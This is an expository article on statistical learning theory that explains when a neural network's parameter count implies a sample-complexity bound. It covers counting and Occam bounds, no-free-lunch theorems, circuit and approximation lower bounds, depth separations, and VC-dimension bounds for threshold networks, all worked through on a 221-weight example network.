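# Parameter counts and sample complexity: when a network that can represent a function can also learn it

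## What it means to argue from parameter count to learnability

A parameter-count argument infers how much data a learner needs from the number of parameters needed to represent the right function. Suppose someone shows that a neural network with a few hundred adjustable weights can compute a rule that separates spam from other email. They might then conclude that a learner needs only some thousands of labelled examples to find that rule, or one nearly as good. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from a sample holds beyond it, has theorems that support this step under certain conditions. Without those conditions, the conclusion can be badly wrong.

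A neural network is a function built from simple units. A threshold unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a network might have 20 inputs, 10 hidden threshold units that each receive all 20 inputs, and one output unit that receives the 10 hidden outputs. The hidden units have 10 × 20 = 200 weights and 10 thresholds, and the output unit has 10 weights and 1 threshold. These adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, so its parameter count, W, is 221.

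### Learning from random examples

In supervised learning, an unknown target function f assigns a label, here 0 or 1, to every possible input. The learner receives a training sample of m inputs, drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution D and labelled by f. It must return a function h that predicts the labels of new inputs. The true error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new input drawn from D. The training error is the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong. The true error matters to anyone using h, but the learner can compute only the training error.

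The learner chooses h from a set of candidates, the hypothesis class H. For a network with fixed wiring, H contains every function the network computes for some setting of its weights.

No learner is guaranteed to recover f exactly from a random sample. The same input could be drawn m times, and even a representative sample will miss some rare inputs. The usual criterion therefore has two tolerances, ε for error and δ for the probability of failure. A learner succeeds if, for every target in the class and every distribution D, it returns a function with true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which this holds.

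The criterion goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). The name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, seems to have come four years later from Angluin and Laird, according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023). In the original definition, a single number sets both ε and δ, and the learner must also finish in a number of steps polynomial in that number, the size of the target program and the number of variables. Many later treatments drop the requirement on running time and study only the number of examples, as parameter-count arguments do.

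### Three kinds of error

A learned network can be wrong for three different reasons. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate them by comparing four functions: the best predictor of any kind (h\*), the best one in the class (h_H), the one in the class that fits the sample best (h_S), and the one that training actually returns (h_out). The excess error of h_out over h\* is then a sum of three gaps:

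err(h_out) − err(h\*) = [err(h_H) − err(h\*)] + [err(h_S) − err(h_H)] + [err(h_out) − err(h_S)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The second is the estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample to choose a function. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because training stops early or gets stuck before reaching the best fit. Enlarging the class typically lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, which more examples reduce.

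A parameter count bears on the approximation and estimation errors but gives no information about the optimisation error. If someone exhibits weights with which the network computes the target, the approximation error is zero. The number of weights then limits the size of the class, and through it the estimation error. Arguing directly from "221 weights suffice" to "a certain number of examples suffices" assumes that the optimisation error is zero.

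### The counting bound

The proof of the simplest theorem of this kind uses only elementary probability. Let H be a finite set of functions that contains the target, and let the learner return any function in H with zero training error.

A function in H is bad if its true error exceeds ε. Any fixed bad function is wrong on a random example with probability greater than ε, so it is right on that example with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it is right on all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

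The learner goes wrong only if at least one bad function survives. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring that to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

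m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every function in H that fits the sample has true error at most ε, so the learner can pick any of them.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, because each further example shrinks the bound on surviving bad functions by a constant factor. At ε = 0.1, doubling the number of candidate functions requires about seven more examples, so a modest sample can be enough for an enormous class.

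Now let H be the set of functions that a network with W weights can compute when each weight is stored in b bits. The weights have 2^(Wb) possible settings, so H contains at most 2^(Wb) functions, and ln|H| ≤ W·b·ln 2. For the 221-weight network at 8 bits per weight, W·b is 1,768 bits and ln|H| is at most 1,225.5. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (1,225.5 + 4.6)/0.1, or about 12,300 examples.

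Nearly all of that total comes from the weights. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 92 examples, whereas halving ε doubles the total. The count of functions is also slightly too high, because reordering the ten hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Correcting for all 10! orderings lowers the total by only about 150 examples.

### What the bound rests on

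The earlier bound assumes that the target lies in the class. Sterkenburg calls this a very strong assumption, and for a rule found in the world we can rarely be sure it holds. Without it, the learner can aim only at the best function in the class, and the proof must show that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. The proof does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expectation. The learner then needs m ≥ 2(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. For the 221-weight network that is about 246,000, twenty times the earlier figure. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only puts the error within 0.1 of the lowest error any function in the class achieves, which may itself be high.

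The learner also has to find a function that fits the examples. The bound applies to any function in H with zero training error, but it doesn't give a procedure for finding one. Valiant used ciphers to illustrate this. A cipher with a 128-bit key is one of at most 2^128 functions, so by the counting bound about 930 examples would be enough. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can produce even an approximation of it from examples.

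The test inputs must come from the same distribution D as the training inputs, because true error is defined only relative to D. Sterkenburg (2026) observes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a follow-up on regularization, that a shift in the inputs between training and use threatens the robustness of whatever the learner found. Even without a shift, ε is an average over D, so a function with 1% error may be wrong on every input of some rare kind.

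H also has to be fixed before the data arrive, because the union bound sums over every function the learner might have returned. If an engineer tries five wirings and keeps the one that fits, the relevant class contains the functions of all five. For the same reason, the 99% confidence applies to the procedure before the data are drawn. Sterkenburg warns that this confidence does not by itself justify concluding that a particular trained function is probably good, although the 2026 paper goes on to accept such guarantees as a justification for the method.

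The weights in the example were 8-bit numbers, which made the class finite. With real-valued weights, |H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, then takes the place of ln|H|. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in 1989 that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning under every distribution.

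### Why the class needs a restriction

We can avoid the strong assumption that the target lies in H by letting H contain every function. If the 20 inputs are binary, they have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and there are 2^1,048,576 ways to label those combinations. The counting bound for the class of all labellings is about 7.3 million examples, roughly seven times the number of combinations that exist.

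A better proof would not make the idea work, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learning algorithm. By this theorem, if the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution and a target function on which the algorithm has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a function with error above 1/8 (for a computer-checked proof, see Hirata (2026), *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*). For inputs of 20 bits, this applies to every sample of up to 524,287 examples.

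The proof takes D to be uniform over 2m inputs. Any sample of m examples leaves out at least m of these inputs. For each missing input v, the possible target functions can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both produce the same sample, so the learner makes the same prediction at v for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all targets, it is therefore wrong half the time on each missing input. At least half the inputs are missing, so its average error is at least 1/4. Some target must have an expected error at least that large, and an elementary inequality converts this bound into the figures of 1/7 and 1/8.

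Wolpert's older theorem of the same name concerns averages instead of worst cases. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version in which, if all labellings are equally likely, every algorithm does only as well as blind guessing on inputs outside its sample, with an error rate of 1/2 for two labels.

Neither theorem contradicts the figure of 12,300. The 221-weight network at 8 bits can compute at most 2^1,768 of the 2^1,048,576 labellings, and the guarantee holds because the learner has ruled out all the others beforehand. A parameter-count argument therefore depends mainly on the reason for believing that the target is among the few that remain.

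Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that such a belief is often reasonable. Almost all random labellings are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the list of labels itself. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors and encoded the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried, and of two standard collections of small photographs, in far fewer bits than random labels would take. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, into images, and proved that convolutional networks, which are designed for pictures, still generalised on them. These results are good evidence that worst-case targets are untypical of the datasets people collect, but they do not show whether any particular target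 can be represented with as few as 221 weights.

Sterkenburg applies simplicity to classes of functions rather than to single functions, because any function f belongs both to the class {f}, which has one member and needs no data, and to the class of all functions, which no learner can handle. A smaller class gives a better guarantee of getting close to the best function in that class. Before the learner sees the sample, only prior knowledge can suggest whether that function is any good. Sterkenburg points out in the 2026 paper that afterwards, if the sample is large enough for training error to be close to true error across the whole class, a high training error will probably show that the class is poor.

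### Occam learning

The counting bound treats every function in H alike. A learner with some idea of which functions are likelier can do better with the same calculation. Before seeing data, assign each function h a binary code of length |h| bits, chosen so that no code is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−|h|) then add up to at most 1. Where the earlier proof shared the failure probability δ equally among the candidates, now allow each function the share δ·2^(−|h|). The union bound goes through as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ every function that fits the sample satisfies

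err(h) ≤ (|h|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If all codes have length W·b, this bound is the same as the earlier one. If someone instead expects most of the 221 parameters to be zero, a suitable code uses 8 bits for the number of non-zero parameters, then 8 bits for the position of each one and 8 for its value. A network with 40 non-zero parameters takes 648 bits, and about 4,540 examples are enough for it, compared with 12,300 under the earlier bound. A network that uses all 221 takes 3,544 bits and needs about 24,600 examples. With this code, the guarantee requires fewer examples for networks with few non-zero parameters and more for networks with many.

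Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, turned this idea into a general result: any polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, use a looser definition of "nearly shortest". For a target of size s bits on inputs of n bits, an Occam algorithm may return a consistent hypothesis of up to (n·s)^α·m^β bits, where m is the number of observations and α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1 are constants. The hypothesis may therefore grow with the sample, but only more slowly. This looser requirement is useful because computing the shortest consistent hypothesis is often intractable.

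The condition β < 1 excludes rote memorization. A table of the sample is always consistent with it, but for 20 binary inputs the table takes 21 bits per example, or about 258,000 bits for 12,300 examples, and it provides no labels for inputs outside the sample. The 221-weight network reproduces the same 12,300 labels from 1,768 bits.

Some classes of functions have short descriptions and can be learned quickly from few examples. One is the class of conjunctions over 20 binary variables, which are rules such as "x₁ is 1 and x₇ is 0". Each variable appears plainly, appears negated or is absent, so there are at most 3^20 rules, and the counting bound comes to 266 examples. A simple, fast algorithm finds a consistent rule by starting with all 40 possible conditions and deleting any that a positive example violates. The counting proof shows only that a small sample is enough, and for threshold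 networks the existence of a fast learner needs a separate argument.

The inequality in these theorems holds even though the code may give its shortest codeword to any function, however complicated, so the theorems do not show that the world is simple. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* also notes that the original results cover only noiseless samples drawn independently from one distribution.

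### The checks

To apply this argument to a real target function, one must first construct a network that computes it to a stated accuracy and count the weights. Converting that count into a number of examples then requires a theorem that applies to the network's types of units and weights. The precision also needs checking, because 8 bits per weight was an assumption. At 32 bits, the same calculation gives about 49,000 examples for the same network.

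The W in the bound is the parameter count of the class of networks that the learner searches. The learner doesn't know the target's exact architecture, so in practice it trains a larger network, whose size has to suit the amount of data available. The parameter count doesn't determine whether training will find good weights in reasonable time, or on which inputs the trained network will be correct.

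## Counting the parameters a target function needs

The representational size of a target function is the smallest number of parameters, or bits, with which some network in a given family computes it to a stated accuracy. Constructing any network that does this gives an upper bound on the size. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they require ruling out every smaller network in the family. The usual method is to count. If there are more target functions than small networks, some targets have no small network.

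### From a circuit to a network

The easiest way to build a network that computes a function of bits is to start from a Boolean circuit, a set of gates such as AND, OR and NOT wired together without loops. Each of these gates is a threshold unit. AND outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 2, OR when x + y ≥ 1, and NOT when −x ≥ 0. A gate with at most two inputs needs at most two weights and one threshold, so a circuit of s gates becomes a network of s units with at most 3s parameters, all small integers.

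Exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, needs more than one threshold unit, because no straight line separates the points (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, build it from three units: an OR, a NAND (the negation of AND), and an AND that combines their outputs. Together these units have nine parameters. The negation of XOR also takes three units, and each of the other two-input gates takes one. A circuit of s two-input gates therefore gives a network with at most 9s parameters.

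The parity of 20 bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A chain of 19 XOR gates computes it, which translates into a network of 57 units and 171 parameters. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units can also compute it, with 441 parameters. Each hidden unit receives all the inputs, the k-th unit outputs 1 when at least k inputs are 1, and the output unit adds the results with alternating weights of +1 and −1. Both counts are upper bounds, so a cleverer construction might use fewer parameters.

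*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) applies the same translation to whole programs. A computation of T steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, unrolls into a circuit of roughly T·log T gates. A rule that takes a million steps to compute therefore has a circuit of perhaps 20 million gates and a network of similar size. Conversely, a small circuit that adds and compares can replace any threshold unit whose weights are whole numbers of moderate size. Circuit size and network size are then always fairly close, so lower bounds for circuits are informative about networks too.

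### Shannon's count

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that most Boolean functions have no small circuit. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. To specify a circuit of s two-input gates, we choose for each gate one of 16 operations and two sources from the n inputs and the s gates. That takes s·(4 + 2·log₂(n + s)) bits, so the number of circuits is at most 2 to that power. For every function to have a circuit of this size, the number of bits must be at least 2^n, so s must be at least about 2^n/(2n).

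For n = 20, specifying a gate takes about 34 bits at the relevant circuit size, so some function needs about 31,000 gates. Typical functions need nearly this many, because circuits of up to 30,000 gates compute fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions of 20 bits. According to *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016), Shannon also proved an upper bound of order 2^n/n, so the hardest functions need more gates than typical ones by at most a constant factor.

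About 30 of the 34 bits for each gate specify its wiring. If a circuit is translated into a network, the number of weights alone therefore leaves out most of the description, unless the wiring was known before the data arrived. With the wiring fixed, only the parameters need to be specified, and a network with 8-bit parameters needs at least 131,072 of them to be able to compute any Boolean function of 20 bits, depending on their values.

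Shannon's argument does not identify a single hard function. Parity is one of the functions it counts, and parity needs only 19 gates.

If a circuit may be wrong on 10% of the inputs, it can approximate about 2^(0.47 × 2^20) functions instead of computing just one, but by the same calculation most targets still need about 17,300 gates. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, prove a more general version of this result in which the target's label at each input is drawn independently, with probabilities that may differ between inputs. If the number of functions a network can compute grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, its error on nearly every target is close to or above a fixed average. When all targets are equally likely, that average is 50%.

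Kůrková and Sanguineti's inequality implies that the 221-parameter network, at 8 bits per parameter, does barely better than guessing on almost all functions of 20 bits. For all but a fraction 10^(−287) of them, every setting of its weights is wrong on at least 47% of the inputs. They also show that a small network can do well when the likely targets lie close to functions it computes. For example, if targets are generated by taking the function computed by one setting of the 221 weights and flipping each label with probability 5%, that setting is wrong on about 5% of the inputs for almost every target.

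### Smooth functions

Many targets have real numbers as inputs and outputs, and these are usually assumed to be smooth. Suppose the target f takes d inputs between 0 and 1, and all its derivatives up to order r exist and are at most 1 in size. We want a network whose uniform error, the largest error on any input, is at most ε.

One can approximate f by cutting the cube of inputs into cells of side h and using a polynomial of degree r − 1 in each cell. By Taylor's theorem the error is of order h^r, so an error of ε requires h to be about ε^(1/r). There are then h^(−d) = ε^(−d/r) cells, and each needs a fixed number of coefficients. Yarotsky turned this scheme into a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has at most c·ε^(−d/r)·(ln(1/ε) + 1) weights, where c depends on d and r.

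A counting argument gives a nearly matching lower bound. A target function can have either a narrow bump or no bump at each of N^d grid points in the cube. The bumps can have height of order N^(−r) without breaking the limit on the derivatives. These choices give 2^(N^d) different targets, and if ε is a third of a bump's height, no network is within ε of two of them. To approximate every target, a network with W weights of b bits must therefore have W·b ≥ N^d, which is of order ε^(−d/r).

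DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that if the weights vary continuously with the target, a network needs at least order ε^(−d/r) of them, whatever their precision. Yarotsky points out that the best weights do not, in general, vary continuously. For d = r = 1, he also gives networks with order 1/(ε·ln(1/ε)) weights, slightly fewer than the 1989 bound of 1/ε. This is possible because the networks' wiring changes with the target and so carries some of the information. Other constructions get below the bound with very deep networks and weights of very high precision.

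The parameter count grows exponentially with d because the exponent is d/r. With two derivatives and ε = 0.1, ε^(−d/r) is 10 for 2 inputs, 100,000 for 10 inputs and 10 billion for 20 inputs. Halving ε at 20 inputs multiplies the count by about a thousand. With 20 inputs and 20 derivatives, ε^(−d/r) is again 10 at ε = 0.1, although the constants left out here also grow with d and r.

### Barron's theorem

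Andrew Barron found in 1993 a class of functions for which the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. The definition uses the Fourier representation, which writes f as a combination of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(i w·x) f̃(w) dw

Here w is a vector that gives the direction and frequency of a wave, and f̃(w) is the wave's amplitude. Barron's class consists of the functions for which C = ∫ |w|·|f̃(w)| dw is finite. C is large when high-frequency waves make up much of the function.

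Mukherjee and Talukdar state the theorem for inputs in a ball of radius R, with any probability distribution over them. For every n, there is a network with one hidden layer of n units, plus a constant, whose mean squared error is at most 4R²C²/n. The hidden units may be threshold units or any others whose output rises from 0 to 1.

The proof draws the hidden units at random. A wave of frequency |w| and amplitude 1 has a slope of at most |w| along its own direction, so over a distance of 2R it rises and falls by at most 2R|w| in total. We can build any such curve from steps whose heights add up to its total rise and fall, and each step is a threshold unit. Adding up all the waves gives f as a constant plus an average over a probability distribution of steps, each of height ±2RC.

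If we draw n of these steps independently and average them, the result at any input x has the correct expected value and a variance of at most 4R²C²/n. The expected squared error, averaged over x, is therefore also at most 4R²C²/n. At least one draw of n steps must have an average squared error within this bound, and those steps are the hidden units.

With R = C = 1, a squared error of 0.01 takes 400 hidden units, which means 8,801 parameters for 20 inputs and 40,801 for 100. That squared error corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, averaged over inputs, whereas the 10 billion above was for the largest error on any input. Barron's condition is also more demanding than it looks, because C can grow with d. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, but for some products of d one-variable functions it grows exponentially. For functions that meet the condition, a better proof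 could improve the result only slightly. In 1996 Makovoz improved the squared error to order n^(−1−1/d), which Mukherjee and Talukdar describe as essentially optimal, and with 20 inputs this only changes the exponent from −1 to −1.05.

### Functions composed of smaller functions

A target with many inputs may combine them a few at a time. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what a theory of deep learning should include, calls a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many functions (in d), each depending on at most a small constant number of variables. If there are s of these functions, each with k inputs and r derivatives, a network wired to match the composition needs on the order of s·ε^(−k/r) parameters to reach error ε, so the exponent contains k instead of d.

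Suppose 20 inputs enter a tree of 19 functions, each with two inputs and two derivatives. With ε = 0.1 at every node, the formula gives 19 × 10 = 190 parameters. This count is too low because errors made low in the tree grow as they move up. If L levels each magnify differences by at most K, Poggio bounds the total error by L·K^(L−1) times the error at one node. With five levels and K = 2, that factor is 80, so each node must be 80 times more accurate to keep the total error within 0.1. This raises the count to 15,200, still far below 10 billion.

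Both Poggio and Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse at any fixed precision. They do so by translating programs into circuits, which are compositionally sparse because each gate has at most three inputs. Danhofer and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to expect sparse composition in practically every learning problem.

The theorem gives limited information about a particular target because it covers every efficiently computable function, including secure ciphers. Danhofer and colleagues note that an efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning. A polynomial bound also doesn't give the actual size, which is enormous for a long program. Sparse composition gives a useful count when someone can identify and count the constituents. The small exponent also depends on a network whose wiring follows the composition,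 so the learner has to know the wiring or choose among many possible ones.

### Shared weights

A network can use the same weight in many places. A convolutional network, for example, applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position along the input. If the 10 hidden units of the 221-parameter network each take their own pair of inputs and share the same two weights and threshold, the network has 14 free parameters, including the output unit's 10 weights and threshold. The counting bound depends on the number of free parameters, however many connections use them. At 8 bits each, the 14 parameters have 2^112 settings, so the bound for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 falls from about 12,300 examples to about 820.

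*How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for real-valued weights and noisy labels. The labels come from a convolutional network with random noise added, and the learner picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the sample. If the network applies a filter of m weights across d inputs and adds up the outputs at all positions, the learner needs about m/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a root-mean-square error of ε. A learner that instead fits a separate weight to each input needs about d/ε². The paper also proves that no method can improve on m/ε² by more than logarithmic factors.

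Their simulations with 64 inputs show the same pattern. The network used a filter of 8 weights and gave each filter position its own output weight. When the filter moved one input at a time, it had 57 positions, so the network had 65 parameters, about as many as the 64 of a plain linear predictor, and the two did about equally well. When the filter moved 4 or 8 inputs at a time, the network had 23 or 16 parameters and did better than the linear predictor.

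These theorems apply only to networks without nonlinearities, which compute linear functions of their input. Du and colleagues report that one step of their proof fails for ReLUs at any sample size. The finite-precision count also applies to nonlinear networks, but it assumes that the target fits the sharing pattern exactly.

### What depth changes

Depth, the number of layers, can greatly change how many parameters a function needs. Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) starts from a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLUs with 7 parameters compute it. Feeding the tent's output into another copy gives two narrower tents, because the first copy's output covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so k copies produce a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth.

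A stack of 20 tents can correctly label 2^20 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1, using 140 parameters. If the tents share their weights, which makes the network recurrent, 7 parameters are enough.

A network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs computes a curve made of at most m + 1 straight pieces. A curve with t pieces crosses the height 1/2 fewer than 2t times, so it splits the points into at most 2t groups, each with a single predicted label. Because the true labels alternate, at least a third of the predictions are wrong in any group of three or more points. For n points, the error is therefore at least (n − 4t)/(3n). To get below an error of 1/6, the network needs at least 131,072 hidden units, or 393,217 parameters. A deeper network can need fewer because composing curves can multiply their numbers of pieces, while summing curves can only add them.

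The sawtooth also helps with less artificial targets than an alternating labelling of a million points. Yarotsky approximates x² by starting from x and subtracting successively finer sawtooths, the j-th divided by 4^j. Nine sawtooths bring the error below one in a million. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 353 ReLUs for the same accuracy, because each straight piece stays that close to the parabola only over a short interval. Yarotsky's networks for smooth functions compute their polynomials from these squares, using xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2 to get products.

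How much depth reduces a network's size depends on how one measures size. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) measure a network by a norm on its weights instead of their number. They prove that, for ReLU networks with a single input, extra depth then enlarges the set of available functions by at most a small constant factor. The sawtooth has slope 2^k, because each tent doubles it, so it needs a large norm at any depth. Telgarsky had already noted that an analysis based on steepness can erase the benefit of depth, whereas one based on VC dimension preserves it. Counting parameters of limited precision also preserves the benefit, since 140 short numbers specify the function.

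Other separations do not need such steep functions. Eldan and Shamir showed in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) that going from two layers to three can save a number of units exponential in the dimension d, with a target whose steepness grows only polynomially in d. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024), Safran, Reichman and Valiant used a target with bounded steepness on inputs in a ball of radius 1. A three-layer network of polynomial size can approximate this target as closely as desired, but a two-layer network has a root-mean-square error of at least 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in d. These results do not establish whether training would find the small deep network.

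### Where a count goes wrong

Counting the weights in a network that can do a task gives only an upper bound for that family of networks, though people often pick a convenient architecture and call its count the size of the task. For the alternating labels, that count could be 393,217, 140 or 7, depending on the architecture. Saying that a task needs N parameters requires a lower bound, which shows that no smaller network in the family can do it. It is also a mistake to apply a small count from a special architecture to a learner that searches a different one; for example, the 7-parameter solution doesn't help someone training a network with a single hidden layer.

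Requiring an exact representation can also inflate the count. Suppose a function of 20 bits copies its first bit, except on a random 1% of the possible inputs, where it outputs the opposite. By Shannon's count, an exact circuit needs about 3,100 gates for most choices of the exceptions. If 1% error is acceptable, no gates are needed, because the first bit can be used directly as the output.

For the same reason, a proof that exact computation requires a large network does not show that approximation does. Safran and colleagues extended a known bound on exact computation by two-layer threshold circuits to approximation. They randomised the input in a way that leaves the correct answer unchanged, which let them turn a network that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all of them, with a moderate increase in size. So if the exact network must be exponentially large, the approximate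 one must be too.

The number of parameters needed also depends on how error is measured. Safran and colleagues cite a result of Hsu and others for functions of bounded steepness on the unit cube. If the inputs are uniformly distributed and the permitted average error is fixed, one hidden layer of width polynomial in d is enough to approximate any of these functions. If the error has to be small on every input, the exponential growth in d from the smoothness rates returns.

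Finally, the class of targets may be too wide. A counting bound shows that some member of a class needs a large network, but not that any particular target does. Lanthaler (2023), in *Operator learning with PCA-Net*, gives an example from physics in which the target is an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. One such operator takes the permeability of the ground at each point and returns the pressure of the water flowing through it. PCA-Net compresses both functions to short lists of numbers and trains a network to map one list to the other. Lanthaler proves that no bound on network size polynomial in 1/ε holds for all operators of bounded steepness, or even for all those with k continuous derivatives. He also proves that such a bound does hold for the groundwater operator and for the equations of viscous fluid flow, which smoothness alone would not guarantee.

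## Turning a parameter count into a number of examples

With real-valued weights, the 221-weight network has infinitely many settings, so the counting bound gives no finite number of examples. But a training sample of m inputs can be labelled with 0s and 1s in at most 2^m ways, so many weight settings must produce the same labelling. If we count labellings instead of functions, the count is finite again.

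### Shattering and VC dimension

The growth function of a class H, written Π(m), is the largest number of different labellings that the functions in H produce on any m inputs. H shatters a set of m inputs if it produces all 2^m labellings of that set. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters.

A threshold unit with two inputs splits the plane along a straight line. It shatters any three points that do not lie on one line, because a line can separate each point from the other two. It cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, which is the XOR problem again, and the unit produces only 14 of the 16 labellings. Its VC dimension is therefore 3. In general, a threshold unit with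 k inputs has VC dimension k + 1, the same as its number of parameters.

Shattering matters because fitting the labels on half of a shattered set does not narrow down the labels on the other half. For every possible labeling of the other half, the class contains a function that also fits the first half.

### Sauer's lemma

Once m exceeds the VC dimension d, the growth function falls below 2^m. Sauer's lemma shows how far below:

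Π(m) ≤ (number of subsets of m points with at most d members) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d.

The growth function therefore changes from exponential to polynomial. A threshold unit with 20 inputs has d = 21, and on 1,000 points it can produce fewer than 2^148 of the 2^1,000 possible labellings.

To prove the lemma, let F be any collection of labellings of m points. We show by induction on the size of F that it shatters at least |F| subsets of the points, counting the empty subset. A single labelling shatters the empty subset. If F has more than one member, some point x gets the label 0 in some members and 1 in others, so we split F into two parts by the label of x. By induction, each part shatters at least as many subsets as it has members, so the two counts add up to at least |F|. None of these subsets contains x, because x has only one label within each part. If both parts shatter the same subset,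 the sum counts it twice, but F also shatters that subset with x added, which makes up for the double counting. So F shatters at least |F| subsets. If the VC dimension is d, these subsets all have at most d points, which gives the lemma.

We cannot simply replace |H| by Π(m) in the counting bound, because the true error of a function depends on inputs outside the sample. The standard proof therefore uses a hypothetical second sample of m examples. If m is at least 8/ε, a function with true error above ε has at least an even chance of getting εm/2 or more of the new examples wrong. So the probability that some such function fits the first sample is at most twice the probability that some function fits the first sample and makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second.

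That event depends only on how functions label 2m points, and there are at most Π(2m) labellings of those. For any one labelling, we can swap examples between the two samples at random without changing the probabilities, since all the examples come from the same distribution. The chance that every mistake lands in the second sample is then at most 2^(−εm/2). By the union bound, the probability that a function with true error above ε fits the sample is at most

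2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2).

If the VC dimension is finite, Π(2m) grows only polynomially, so the last factor eventually makes the product as small as we like.

### Counting the labellings of a network

To apply this to a network, we need its growth function. Baum and Haussler (1989) bounded it in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* by counting the labellings each unit can produce, one unit at a time.

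Fix m inputs to the 221-weight network. The first hidden unit has VC dimension 21, so by Sauer's lemma it can label the m inputs in at most (em/21)^21 ways. The same holds for each of the other nine hidden units. Once we have chosen a labelling for every hidden unit, each of the m inputs reaches the output unit as a fixed list of ten bits. The output unit has VC dimension 11, so it can label these m lists in at most (em/11)^11 ways. Multiplying the choices gives at most

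(em/21)^210 · (em/11)^11

labellings for the whole network. The exponents add up to 221, the parameter count.

The same multiplication works for any network of threshold units without loops, if we take the units in an order in which each receives signals only from the inputs and earlier units. For N units and W parameters, the product is largest when every unit has the same number of parameters, W/N. This gives the general bound

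Π(m) ≤ (Nem/W)^W for m ≥ W.

For the example, N = 11 and W = 221. On a sample of 12,300 inputs, the bound limits the network to about 2^2,365 labellings, even if its weights have unlimited precision. This is the number of settings the network would have with about 10.7 bits per weight. With 8-bit weights, it has 2^1,768 settings.

The VC dimension of a network with at least two units is below 2W·log₂(eN), which is about 2,170 for the example. To shatter m inputs, the network must produce all 2^m labellings of them, but it can produce at most (Nem/W)^W. At m = 2W·log₂(eN), 2^m equals (eN)^(2W) and the bound equals (2eN·log₂(eN))^W. The bound is smaller because 2·log₂(eN) is less than eN when N is at least 2, so the network cannot shatter that many inputs.

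### A number of examples that is enough

Baum and Haussler combined the growth function with a theorem of Vapnik that also allows some training errors. Suppose the sample size satisfies

m ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε)

and training finds weights that label at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the sample correctly. Then the network's true error is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W). For the 221-weight network with ε = 0.1, this requires about 577,500 examples. The probability of failure is then below 10^(−143), far smaller than anyone needs.

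The theorem applies whenever training reaches an error of at most ε/2 on the sample, a condition the learner can check. It doesn't assume that the target lies in the class, or even that there is a target function, since the labels may be partly random. If the labels are too noisy or the network is too small, training will not reach that error and the theorem gives no guarantee.

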